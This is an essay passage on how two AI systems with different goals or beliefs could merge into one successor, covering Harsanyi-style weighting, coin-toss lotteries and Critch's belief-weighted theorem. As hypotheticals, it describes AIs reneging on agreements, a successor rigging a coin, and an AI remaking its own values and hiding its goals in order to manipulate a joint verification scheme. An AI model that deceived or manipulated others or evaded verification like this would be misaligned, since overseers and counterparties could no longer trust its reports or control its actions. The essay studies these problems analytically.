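Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who must decide where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. If these were the only options, they would choose Boston, because Bob's preference is much stronger. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. He would like living there far better than in either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob already does very well in the other 80% of cases.

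These utilities fit the story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the only options are Atlanta and Boston, the product of Alice's and Bob's utilities is 0 for Atlanta and 0.15 for Boston, so the couple prefers Boston. While the offer is still pending, the plan "California, otherwise Atlanta" gives Alice 0.36 and Bob 0.8, for a product of 0.288. The plan "California, otherwise Boston" gives them 0.3 and 0.9, for a product of 0.27. Mixing each city with the same 80% chance of California reverses the couple's preference, which violates independence.

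One worry is that somebody could exploit them. Suppose the offer falls through, and a stranger offers, for a penny, to move them to Boston instead of Atlanta. Without the California branch they would prefer Boston, so it seems they should pay. Garrabrant says they would decline, because they judge the plan as a whole, including the California branch that did not happen. Decision theorists call an agent "updateless" if it keeps to the policy it would have chosen before it learned which branch it was in.

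*On The Independence Axiom* explains more generally why this works. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that independence follows from two properties. Dynamic consistency means that the agent carries out the plan it made. Consequentialism, as Hammond used the term, means that at each point the agent considers only what can still happen. An agent that violates independence must give up one of these, but it needs only dynamic consistency to avoid paying a trader to change its mind. The philosopher Edward McClennen described a "resolute" chooser that keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism. It picks the best plan for the whole tree of possibilities and then follows it, even where it would choose something else if it decided afresh. Machina's mother is resolute when she tells Benjamin that he has had his chance.

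A successor that ranks lotteries by Garrabrant's score needs to be resolute. Suppose the coin picks paperclips and the successor then considers only what can still happen. All paperclips scores 0 and another toss scores 0.5, so it tosses again. It would keep tossing whatever the result, pay for each toss if it had to, and never make anything. The article also describes a "sophisticated" chooser, which foresees its own later choices and plans around them. Such a successor could use a coin only if something prevented a second toss.

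*On The Independence Axiom* lists several theories that give up independence, but most of them are little help to a merged AI. According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, the standard objection to independence comes from Allais and Ellsberg preferences. In the Allais case, people choose a certain million over a gamble with a higher average prize, but take more risk when neither option is certain. This is caution about risk, and Diamond's preference for a coin toss over both of its results is a larger departure from independence. Betweenness, one of the theories on the list, replaces independence with the weaker rule that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent to any mixture of them. This rule still forbids Diamond's preference.

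The couple may also not need to violate anything. One commenter told Garrabrant that they could have an ordinary utility function that depends on whether Bob got the offer. With the numbers above, the function doesn't even need to depend on the offer. Fixed weights of 0.7 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob make California worth 0.51, Atlanta 0.42 and Boston 0.36, so the couple go to California if they can and to Atlanta if they can't, and they refuse the stranger's penny. The only difference is that if California had never been possible, Garrabrant's couple would have chosen Boston, while a couple with these weights would still choose Atlanta.

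So the couple have no set of weights that stays the same whatever options they start with. Dai made the same observation about Nash bargaining in the discussion of *A fungibility theorem*, and the reply there was that an agent should choose one policy covering every situation it might face. Garrabrant answers that his couple may fail to foresee that the offer could vanish. If it does, they ask what they would have agreed on had they thought about it and then do that, which a successor with weights built in at the start cannot do.

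Another commenter pointed out that Bob could compensate Alice, which would leave both better off than Atlanta would. Garrabrant agreed that if the two can transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximize a sum of their utilities and settle the difference with a payment, but he had deliberately chosen a decision too large to compensate for. This limits how widely the example applies, but compensation would not work for Dai's agents either, since the AI that gets less than 90% gains nothing from its share.

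### Ngo's coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI to work independently, made a broader case in 2025. He wants a theory that describes people, companies and countries as coalitions of smaller agents, and he considers the weighted sum too rigid for this. In his example, Alice and Bob each have utility that is linear in the amount of cake they get, and they want to form one agent that maximizes a weighted average of their utilities. Whoever has the larger weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent to how the cake is divided, and a tiny incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them.

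Alice and Bob could toss a coin between the first two options, but then the pair would not be acting as an expected-utility maximizer, and whoever lost would have a strong incentive to back out. Ngo sees these difficulties as signs that nothing in the merged agent separately protects either one's interests. Alice and Bob might want the agent to value fairness between them, but a weighted average of their utilities cannot represent that. The risk to each of them is greatest when they cannot work out in advance every situation the agent will face.

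He adds a problem about honesty. Often the only way to learn another agent's utilities is to ask, and the other agent may lie. So he recommends that parties agree on an incentive-compatible decision procedure, one in which each does best by following the rules. The familiar example is "I cut, you choose". Others include giving each party sole charge of one type of decision, picking a party at random for each decision, and voting between two options. The parties would bargain over the procedure, which they can apply to problems nobody foresaw. Ngo compares the possibilities roughly like this:

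| What the parties agree on | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A complete policy | Pareto-efficient | Gives no guidance on new problems |
| An expected-utility maximizer | Obeys the axioms | Inflexible, and the parties may be unable to construct it |
| A decision procedure | Flexible, and the parties can construct it | Open to manipulation, and its behaviour is hard to predict |
| An incentive-compatible procedure | Flexible, and resists manipulation | Hard to design |

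One commenter thought that the cake example failed to take linear utility seriously. Suppose cake is equally likely to turn out cheaper to provide for Alice or for Bob. Both should then want an agent that weights them equally and gives all the cake to whoever is cheaper to serve. Each gets everything in half of the cases, and the total is larger because the agent always serves the cheaper person, so before they know who that will be, both expect slightly more than half a cake. If the costs differ or rise with quantity, the parties can change the weights and still add up utilities.

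Ngo granted the point for ideal bargainers but said that it fails once they are slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob each have a reason to lie about how hard it is to provide them with cake. Whichever learns that it will get nothing has a reason to defect. An ally of Alice could also sell to the coalition at a discount on condition that Alice gets the goods, which would draw Bob's resources into serving Alice. These problems of trust would affect many procedures besides a weighted sum. However, a procedure that gives each party its own decisions leaves both with some control, which a weighted sum does not.

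When another commenter argued that two AIs would surely want to reach the Pareto frontier, Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If each spouse is responsible for some of the decisions, their choices will sometimes conflict. It would be efficient for one spouse to decide everything while taking the other's utility into account, but the other would not trust an unchecked ruler to keep doing so. Ngo therefore considers only mergers that the parties can build out of the existing agents, and he accepts that the results may fall short of the frontier. His conclusion is compatible with the argument from efficiency because he does not assume that the merger is efficient.

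Ngo's model for combining values is voting, specifically the random ballot that Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for weighing moral theories. Each voter names an option, and one ballot drawn at random determines the outcome. With one vote each, the paperclip AI and the staple AI each have a 50% chance of getting their choice. If the mixed universe is worth 0.7 to both, they gain by agreeing to switch their votes to it, and if it is worth 0.4 they don't. The weakness, as Ngo notes, is that voters who can bargain have a reason to start from extreme positions so that others will make concessions to get them to move.

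### Drawing the lot before building the successor

The main reply is that the parties can have their lottery and an ordinary successor too. A participant in the 2013 discussion recalled proposing this to Dai in an email of January 2011. It works as follows:

1. The parties agree on a point on the frontier, such as (0.5, 0.5).
2. They write this point as a lottery over efficient outcomes, here a fair coin between all paperclips and all staples. For each outcome they find a weighted sum that leads a successor to choose it.
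3. They draw the lot.
4. They build a successor that maximizes the weighted sum belonging to the result, and it takes over their resources.

Each party's expected utility before the draw is the average over the possible successors, which is what the parties agreed on. Every possible successor maximizes expected utility. Neither party has to prefer a lottery to both of its outcomes. The paperclip AI prefers the coin flip only to all staples, and the staple AI prefers it only to all paperclips.

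Step 2 can be done in more than one way, and the choice matters if the successor meets options that nobody foresaw. The crudest method gives all the weight to the AI that wins a coin toss, so the successor serves only that AI. If a mixed universe worth 0.7 to each AI later becomes possible, this successor ignores it, and each AI's expected utility from the merger is only 0.5. The recipe from cousin_it, a random choice among weighted sums with tie-breakers, does better. Both possible successors would maximize u₁ + u₂, and the coin would decide only whose utility breaks ties. Either successor would make the new mixed universe, which has a sum of 1.4.

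Tie-breaking works only if the tie is exact, though. In Dai's 60% example, paperclips have a 90% chance of success and staples 91%. A successor that maximizes u₁ + u₂ then pursues staples whichever tie-breaker it has, so winning the coin toss doesn't help the paperclip AI. The parties can correct the weights if they know the chances, but they may not know them.

A later forum comment proposes drawing the weights themselves at random. The commenter divides every conflict into bargaining, which decides what outcome the parties aim for, and enforcement, which keeps them from cheating. On this view, the parties should bargain over a probability distribution over weights, rather than a single pair of weights, and build the successor with one sample from it.

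Suppose the weights are equally likely to be 0.6 and 0.4 in favour of either AI, and the chances of success are 90% for paperclips and 91% for staples. If the draw favours the paperclip AI, the successor pursues paperclips (0.54 against 0.364), and if it favours the staple AI, the successor pursues staples. Each AI keeps an even chance that the successor will pursue its goal, as long as neither goal's chance of success falls below two thirds of the other's. Either successor would also choose a mixed universe worth 0.7 to each AI, but not one worth 0.52. With weights closer to one half, the successor would accept more compromises, but smaller errors about the chances could change which goal it pursues. The theorem doesn't determine how far to tilt the weights, which depends on whether the parties are more worried about missing compromises or about misjudging the chances.

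### Whether the successor embodies the parties' preference

Dai granted that the recipe works technically, but he objected that the parties themselves choose the lottery because they jointly prefer it to either result. They use the coin and an ordinary successor only to carry out that choice. He argued that if someone's preferences can be realized only by tossing a coin to decide which expected-utility maximizer to build, those preferences do not themselves satisfy the axioms. The recipe therefore does not help anyone who wants an AI that has the joint preference. He had the same doubt about Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI's utility function could depend on the result of a coin toss.

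Somebody asked in reply what it meant for agents to have preferences jointly. Garrabrant faced the same challenge and asked why we should say that Bob has preferences but the couple doesn't, when Bob also has conflicting wishes. His critics answered that "preference" suggests properties that collective choice rules don't have. They would call the couple's rule a mechanism or an institution, which may violate the axioms for good practical reasons.

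The paperclip AI would accept a deal that gives it an even chance, whatever the deal is called. The objection is stronger when the successor faces a situation the parties did not foresee. Suppose they settled on weights that were fair for the options they knew, and it then turns out that the same resources can produce twice the utility for the paperclip AI. A successor with equal weights and linear utilities now makes only paperclips. The staple AI would have accepted this in advance if the discovery had been equally likely to favour staples. But if neither AI thought about such discoveries, neither considered that bargain. An agent that acted on their joint preference could ask what they would have agreed on, as Alice and Bob do when the offer vanishes.

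Such an agent would have to reconstruct a hypothetical negotiation, including what each side would have expected from fighting, and different reconstructions would give different answers. Neither Dai nor Garrabrant gives a procedure for this. Fixing the weights at the start avoids the problem, but it holds the parties to a bargain they made in ignorance.

### When the loser would rather renege

Ngo's objection to the coin is about what happens after the toss, and it depends on when the parties give up their resources. In Dai's 90% example, if the two AIs toss the coin while each still controls its own territory and weapons, going along with the plan is worth 0.5 to each before the toss, against 0.3 for war. After the toss, it is worth 0 to the loser, while war is still worth 0.3, so the loser fights. Both AIs can foresee this, so the agreement is worth only 0.3 to each from the start, no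 more than war.

If the benefit were divisible, the parties could give the loser a large enough share that it would gain nothing by fighting. With linear utilities, for example, the winner could take 70% of the universe and leave 30%, and each AI's expected utility would still be 0.5. But this doesn't work for two AIs that each need at least 90% of the universe to succeed. Ngo's objection is therefore strongest in the case where a lottery is indispensable.

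One reader of Dai's 2008 example had a different order in mind. First both AIs delegate their power, then they make a toss that both trust, and then a new AI is built that maximizes one of the two utility functions. A simple machine can hold the resources in the meantime, wait for the result, build the matching successor and hand everything over. Neither AI has anything left to fight with at the time of the toss, so the loser can't back out even though it still wants to.

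The parties could also hand everything to the successor and let it hold the draw, but then it needs a reason to hold the draw and obey the result. An expected-utility maximizer with equal weights is indifferent between tossing the coin and simply choosing, so it will skip the toss if tossing has even a slight disadvantage. A successor that ranks lotteries by Garrabrant's score prefers to toss, but it stops at the first result only if it is resolute, and the parties would have to verify that it always will be.

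In the third design, which follows from Yudkowsky's suggestion, the successor's utility function equals u₁ if the coin lands heads and u₂ if it lands tails. This agent maximizes expected utility over outcomes that include the coin's result, and it obeys that result without any further commitment. But it may prefer one result to the other. If heads leads to a 90% chance of success and tails to a 91% chance, a fair toss is worth 0.905 to the successor and guaranteed tails is worth 0.91, so it would rig the coin if it could do so with little effort. The parties could rescale one half of the function to cancel the difference, but only if they knew the chances in advance. It's safer to toss the coin before the successor starts to act, so that it cannot influence the result.

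The draw should therefore happen after the resources are transferred and before the successor starts. This answers the objection that the loser will renege, provided that both parties can trust the intermediary machine and the draw itself.

### What makes a draw trustworthy

Both parties must be unable to predict the draw before they are bound by it. Dai raised this in 2013, when another participant argued that an AI could leave some people worse off as long as those people could not foresee it. He replied that they must be unable to foresee it even if they knew every detail of how the AI worked, because otherwise each of them would plan to study the design and then try to stop the project if they learned they would be worse off.

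Writing a pseudo-random number generator into the successor's code would not hide the result from the parties. The generator's numbers look random but follow from the program and its starting value. Each party will insist on inspecting the code before agreeing, and can then run the generator and learn the result.

The two AIs may also be able to prevent each other from biasing the draw, using a standard cryptographic method that needs no outside referee. Each AI secretly chooses 0 or 1 and publishes an encoded version of its choice, which the other AI can't read and which it can't change later. Both then reveal their numbers. Paperclips win if the numbers match, and staples win if they differ. An AI that chooses at random can be sure that the chance of a match is one half, whatever the other AI has done.

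The procedure is vulnerable when the numbers are opened, because whichever AI sees the other's number first knows the result and can refuse to open its own. The rules could count a refusal as a loss, but a loser that still had its weapons would have no reason to follow the rules. No party can refuse in this way if the machine that holds the resources also holds the numbers.

Finally, both AIs have to be sure that the successor matches the result. Dai argued in July 2008 that AIs need to check a new agent only once, while they build it. Tim Freeman, another contributor to the same mailing list, supplied a method that Dai later called secure joint construction. Two AIs jointly monitor the building of a new one, so that both know which program it runs. The AI being replaced then gives it everything and shuts down. The AIs can use the same method to build the machine that holds the resources.

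Ngo objected that this works only for programs with an explicit utility function. If an AI's goals are spread through an uninterpretable neural network, the other side can't learn them by watching the construction. An AI could even exploit the method by rebuilding itself to be really furious when it gets no cake, and then demanding more cake because of it. The reply was that the parties should not take reported or even current utility functions at face value, and could try to work out each other's original goals from their training histories. Ngo doubted this, because the ability to hide goals grows along with the ability to detect them.

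Tossing a coin between the two AIs' favourite outcomes requires less information than maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities. Each AI only has to name its favourite, not report how much it would value a compromise, and it cannot gain by naming something else. The coin toss is therefore one of the incentive-compatible procedures that Ngo is looking for, although the AIs still have to agree on the probabilities, and each has a reason to exaggerate its chances in a war. If they want a successor that can also recognize good compromises, they have to reveal how much they value those compromises, which again gives them reasons to lie.

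### Whose rationality the theorem requires

Both sides accept that an expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a lottery to all its outcomes, and that two expected-utility maximizers can have good reason to agree on a lottery. They disagree about which agent has to satisfy the expected-utility axioms.

Those who favour drawing first apply the axioms to each party and to the successor, but not to the agreement between the parties, because a bargain has no preferences that could be irrational. On their view, Harsanyi's theorem describes whatever successor the parties switch on, and the toss is part of how they came to build it. Dai and Garrabrant instead judge the merger as a whole, from the start of negotiations. Judged this way, the parties together choose the coin toss over either of its results. Dai and Garrabrant say that if this is a reasonable thing for two AIs to do together,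 the theory of rational choice should allow it. Ngo partly agrees with them, but he also doubts that real parties can build the successor that the draw requires.

When randomizing loses no value, the two views of a merger imply the same choices among efficient outcomes, because every outcome of an efficient lottery has the same weighted sum. They imply different choices when randomizing does lose value. Suppose the only coin both AIs trust carries a 10% risk of ruining the universe. The AIs can make all paperclips, make all staples, or use this coin, which gives each an expected utility of 0.45. They will use the coin, because each would veto the other's favourite and expects only 0.3 from war. An expected-utility maximizer whose utility is a weighted sum of theirs would not use it. For any weights that sum to 1, one of the two certain outcomes is worth at least 0.5 to the maximizer, and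 the coin is worth 0.45.

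## When the parties hold different beliefs

In the unanimity proof and in nearly every example so far, the parties agree on all probabilities. But two AIs with different goals may also disagree about facts, and they would then have to settle which probabilities the successor uses. Averaging their probabilities is the obvious compromise, but it can lead both AIs to refuse the merger.

### Dai's safe

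Dai gave an example in his September 2008 message. Two AIs, A and B, find an alien artifact that looks like a safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they can try to open it the next day, at a cost of $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind because they have different priors, the probabilities an agent starts with before it sees any evidence.

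If the two AIs don't merge, each tries its own combination and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. If they merge into a successor that averages their beliefs, the successor gives each combination a probability of about 0.45, the average of 0.9 and almost 0. Trying either one is worth about 1.35, which is less than 2, so the successor tries neither. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

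The successor goes wrong by judging each AI's interests partly by the other AI's beliefs. With equal weights, it values a plan at

¼ · (E_A[u_A] + E_B[u_A] + E_A[u_B] + E_B[u_B])

where E_B[u_A], for example, is A's expected utility according to B's beliefs. When A decides whether to merge, it considers only E_A[u_A], and B considers only E_B[u_B]. The two middle terms matter to neither of them.

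A successor without the middle terms would try both combinations and give the contents to whichever AI was right. Each AI would expect 2.7, as it does alone. This successor would act as though two incompatible guesses were each 90% likely to be correct, so its choices wouldn't fit any single set of probabilities.

### Critch's theorem

In 2017 Critch proved that when beliefs differ, every efficient successor has to treat the parties in this way. By his lemma from the section on efficiency, an efficient policy maximizes w₁·EU₁ + w₂·EU₂, with each expected utility based on that party's own beliefs. The theorem describes what such a policy does partway through, after some observations. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some fixed starting weights, it always chooses the action a that maximizes

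w₁·P₁(o)·E₁[u₁ | o, a] + w₂·P₂(o)·E₂[u₂ | o, a]

Here o is everything the successor has observed so far. P₁(o) is the probability of those observations under the first party's original beliefs, given the actions the successor took. E₁[u₁ | o, a] is the utility the first party would now expect if the successor took action a and then continued with its policy.

The successor therefore uses each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party. It also multiplies each party's starting weight by a measure of how well that party predicted what happened.

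The proof replaces the two parties with one imaginary decision problem. Before the successor starts, somebody tosses a coin that lands heads with probability w₁ and tails with probability w₂, and the successor never sees the coin. If it lands heads, the world works as the first party believes and the right utility function is u₁. If it lands tails, the world works as the second party believes and the right utility function is u₂.

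1. In this imaginary problem, the expected utility of a policy is w₁·EU₁ + w₂·EU₂. By the lemma, a policy is efficient for the two parties exactly when it is optimal for the imaginary problem with some weights.
2. The imaginary problem has one utility function and one set of probabilities, so the best policy is the best choice at every step, given what the successor has seen.
3. What the successor has seen tells it something about the coin. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads is now proportional to w₁·P₁(o), and the probability of tails to w₂·P₂(o).
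4. The successor weights the two parties' utilities by these probabilities, which gives the formula.

If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal, so they cancel and the weights never change. Harsanyi's weighted sum is this special case.

Dai concluded from the safe example that we should not expect merged AIs to satisfy standard decision theory. In Critch's construction, the successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, but in a world with an extra, invented fact about which party is right. Critch warns against taking the coin too seriously, since it ties what is true to what is worth pursuing, which many philosophers consider a confusion. He speculates that a person who acted for a mixture of outlooks in this way might experience the shift in weight between them as finding the answer to a moral question.

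### Rain and the settling of bets

Suppose the paperclip AI gives rain tomorrow a probability of 90%, the staple AI gives it 50%, and they start with equal weights. If it rains, we multiply each AI's weight by the probability it gave to rain, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the paperclip AI and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the staple AI. Only the ratio matters, so we can rescale these products to add up to 1, making the weights about 0.64 and 0.36. If it stays dry, the products are 0.05 and 0.25, and the weights become about 0.17 and 0.83.

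Before they know the weather, each AI expects its weight to be more than half. The paperclip AI expects 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.6, and the staple AI expects 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.83, also about 0.6. Both can expect more than half only because they disagree about how likely each kind of weather is, just as two people who bet on a fact can both expect to gain.

Each AI expects to do better than it would under an even split. If each AI's utility is the square root of its share of the universe, the paperclip AI receives about 76% of the universe after rain and 4% after a dry day. Judged by their own beliefs, the paperclip AI's expected utility is 0.81 and the staple AI's is 0.73, while an even split would give each of them 0.71. Neither AI cares about the weather, but the successor's division of the universe now depends on it. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares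 this to two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year doesn't matter to either of them, but whoever holds the money needs to know it to pay the winner.

They also show that fixed weights can't produce such a bet. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27. But if the robot has fixed weights and Alice's is between 1/3 and 2/3, it splits the cake whatever the colour, so each gets 20. If her weight is below 1/3, Bob gets everything, and if it is above 2/3, she does. At exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could let the colour decide,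 but Alice would still never get more than half.

If the parties start with equal weights, Critch's formula raises Alice's weight to 0.9 when the cake is red, and she gets the whole cake. In his interpretation, an efficient successor settles a bet between the parties at every observation, and both parties would not want any further bet that it could settle.

### How far the weights can move

Desai, Critch and Russell built a small version of such an agent for *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. It walks across a grid towards one of two goals. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants goal 2 and believes that moves fail 20% of the time.

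In a test where every move succeeds, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplies the first party's weight, relative to the second's, by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes multiply it by about 6. In a test where moves can fail, the first move failed. The first party had considered that impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

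The researchers also simulated what the losing party could expect at each point, judged by its own beliefs. The second party's expectations held up until the agent turned, and then fell sharply. The first party lost all hope after one move. The experiment is too simple to show how well the method would work in practice, but it illustrates the paper's warning that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. As with a coin toss, the remedy is for the parties to give up their resources before the successor settles any bet.

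In Dai's safe example, suppose there are 1,000 possible combinations, and each AI spreads its remaining 10% probability evenly over the 999 it doesn't favour. Each then gives the other's combination a probability of about 0.0001. If A's combination opens the safe, A's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and B's by 0.0001, so the successor ignores B almost completely from then on, even in matters unrelated to the safe. If neither combination works, the weights stay equal, since both AIs gave that result the same probability.

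Small disagreements can also have a large effect if they last. Suppose the successor has a sensor that reads either 0 or 1. One AI correctly believes it reads 1 in 60% of cases, while the other insists on 50%. After 100 readings with 60 ones, the first AI's weight has grown by a factor of about 7.5 relative to the other's. After 1,000 readings with 600 ones, the factor is about 500 million. A successor that observes a lot would end up serving whichever party had the better priors.

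An AI can limit this loss by doubting its own beliefs a little, and it risks losing everything only if it is certain, or almost certain, that it is right. If the second AI gives at least a 1% chance that the first one's whole view of the world is correct, its probability for any series of observations is at least 1% of the first AI's, so the ratio of the weights can never move against it by more than a factor of 100.

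### One set of beliefs cannot respect everyone

Economists studied differing beliefs long before Critch. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, asked whether a group could form its beliefs from its members' beliefs, form its values from its members' values, and then maximize expected utility like an individual. They also required that the group adopt any belief all its members share and that its decisions always be Pareto optimal. They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs meets these conditions, so the group must adopt the beliefs of one member. Mongin (1995) proved a similar impossibility result in Savage's framework of subjective probabilities.

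The paperclip AI and the staple AI show why. Suppose the successor has one utility function, with ruin at 0, all paperclips at w₁ and all staples at w₂, and gives rain some probability q. Compare two gambles:

- all paperclips if it rains, and ruin if it doesn't
- all paperclips with a 90% chance, from a random device that everybody trusts, and ruin otherwise

The paperclip AI, which gives rain a probability of 90%, is indifferent between getting paperclips if it rains and having a 90% chance of getting them. So is the staple AI, which gets nothing from either option. If the successor is also indifferent, then w₁·q = w₁·0.9, where q is the successor's probability of rain and w₁ is the weight it gives the paperclip AI's utility. So either q is 0.9 or w₁ is 0. Now replace the paperclips with staples and the 90% chance with 50%, the staple AI's probability of rain. Both AIs are again indifferent,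 so either q is 0.5 or w₂, the staple AI's weight, is 0. Since q can't be both 0.9 and 0.5, one of the AIs must have a weight of zero, and the successor has to use the other's beliefs.

Critch's successor satisfies both conditions because it assigns a value of w₁ × 0.9 to paperclips if it rains and w₂ × 0.5 to staples if it rains. To do so, it gives up the assumption that an outcome is equally good whatever else is true about the world. With equal starting weights, all paperclips are worth 0.64 to it after rain and 0.17 after a dry day.

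Later work has tried to avoid this result by allowing less precise beliefs. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, describes a 2016 theorem by Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon about agents who have a set of probabilities and prefer one plan to another only if it is better under all of them. Suppose the paperclip AI considers every probability of rain from 80% to 95% reasonable, and the staple AI every probability from 40% to 85%. A successor can respect both AIs' preferences by using probabilities between 80% and 85%. If the two ranges don't overlap, it has to ignore one of the AIs.

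Nakamura extends this to agents who find some probabilities more plausible than others. He proves that the successor still has to ignore at least one party unless there is a belief that every party considers *most* plausible. If the paperclip AI's best guess is 90% and the staple AI's is 89%, the successor can't give weight to both, even if each considers the other's figure almost as plausible as its own.

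### Agreement based on contradictory beliefs

These results assume that the successor must follow the parties wherever they agree. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argued that this requirement is unreasonable when the parties agree only because their factual beliefs conflict.

Their example is a duel between two gentlemen, either of whom can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and his own death at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so each expects at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel and prefers to fight. But if they agreed on who was likely to win, whatever the probability, their expected utilities would add up to −4, so at least one of them would refuse. Economists call agreement that depends on conflicting beliefs spurious unanimity, a term Mongin introduced.

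Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should not count the gentlemen's agreement as a reason for the duel, though they don't claim that the duel should not take place. They restrict Pareto indifference to plans whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. This weaker condition removes the impossibility. Society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and its probabilities a weighted sum of theirs.

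Surprisingly, a condition about events whose probabilities the members agree on also determines society's probabilities for events they disagree on. The proof starts from an event to which every member gives probability one half. Each member is indifferent between a bet that yields a good outcome if the event happens and a bad one if it doesn't, and the reverse bet. Society must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event probability one half. The proof then shows that society's probability for any event is a combination of the members' probabilities with fixed weights. Stronger conditions, of the kind that Harsanyi and Mongin used, are needed to guarantee that the weights are positive.

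The successor they describe is the one that Dai's AIs refused to build. It averages the two beliefs about the safe and tries neither combination. It still learns from experience, because updating an average of two beliefs by Bayes' rule moves it towards whichever one predicts better. But the party whose belief predicts better gains influence only over the successor's beliefs, whereas in Critch's successor that party also gains influence over the goals.

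In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013), Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler later proposed a test for which agreements should count. They accept trade based on different tastes, since tastes can't be wrong, but trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody is mistaken. They therefore count a plan as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and there is some shared belief under which everyone would still prefer it. The cake bet fails this test, because Alice prefers it to an even split only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. Trying both combinations on the safe fails too, since each AI needs its own guess to be more than 2/3 likely.

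Spurious unanimity can also affect the choice of a decision procedure. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters favour an amendment and others oppose it, and each side believes that more than two thirds of voters share its view. Both sides support a two-thirds rule because each expects to win under it. Parties to a merger who agree on a procedure instead of a utility function, as Ngo recommends, could make the same mistake.

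*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses a different restriction, which requires society to follow the members' agreement when they have the same tastes about the relevant outcomes, even if their beliefs differ. Suppose the only possible results are the mixed universe and ruin, and the paperclip AI and the staple AI both think that one plan is more likely than another to avoid ruin. A successor that averages their beliefs will agree, because if both AIs give that plan the higher probability of avoiding ruin, the average will too. Averaging overrides the parties' agreement only when they disagree about both values and facts.

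### Other ways to combine probabilities

An ordinary average has its own drawback, because the result depends on when the parties merge. Suppose both AIs see the barometer fall, which they agree is twice as likely before rain as before a dry day. The paperclip AI's probability of rain rises from 90% to about 95%, and the staple AI's from 50% to 67%. If they merge after seeing the barometer fall, the average is about 81%. If they had merged beforehand, the successor would have started at 70% and moved to about 82%.

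A geometric average avoids this. It raises the parties' probabilities for each outcome to powers that serve as weights, multiplies them, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With equal weights, it gives a 75% chance of rain before the barometer falls and 86% afterwards, whether the AIs merge before or after seeing it fall. But it doesn't help with the safe. With 1,000 combinations, each AI considers the other's guess nearly impossible, so the geometric average gives each guess a probability of only about 8%, and a try is worth only 0.24.

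In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (September 2025), Lee, Kondor and Ngo use geometric averages to model how several agents could form a larger one. They describe each agent by a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both what the agent predicts and what it tries to bring about. An agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. An agent benefits from joining a group if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

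For example, suppose each of the two AIs assigns a probability of 90% to the mixed universe, 8% to a universe of its own favourite item, and 2% to a universe of the other's favourite item. Under the geometric average, these probabilities become about 92%, 4% and 4%, and each AI's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360. Under an ordinary average, they become 90%, 5% and 5%, and each AI's expected utility falls to −0.417.

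Lee and colleagues prove that the geometric average can benefit every member only if there are at least three possible outcomes, and that the ordinary average can never do so. They compare the ordinary average to choosing one member at random as dictator. The member with the most concentrated distribution always loses from an ordinary average with members who differ from it, because its expected utility is lower when the outcome is drawn from one of their distributions than when it is drawn from its own.

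They also prove that an agent made up of smaller agents can gain from joining a group while one of those smaller agents loses. A party to a merger may therefore agree to terms that harm some of its own parts.

These results concern a different question from Dai's. The model uses one distribution to represent both an agent's goals and its beliefs, so it can't describe two AIs that want different things and also disagree about the combination of a safe. It does suggest that a geometric average is the better choice when the parties combine goals expressed as probabilities.

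### Whether the parties would share their evidence first

Averaging beliefs seems wrong for Dai's safe because he stipulated that the AIs have different priors. Suppose instead that they started with the same priors, and A saw scratches on the dial while B decoded a symbol on the plaque. If they tell each other everything, they will have the same probabilities, perhaps 45% for each combination. Neither will then want to pay for a try, so a successor that doesn't try does what both want.

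Critch's theorem applies only to disagreement that remains after this kind of exchange. He assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still doesn't want to revise its own. He notes that bargaining itself should change beliefs, since each party learns from how the other behaves. For example, an AI whose rival offers to bet on rain should consider what the rival might know.

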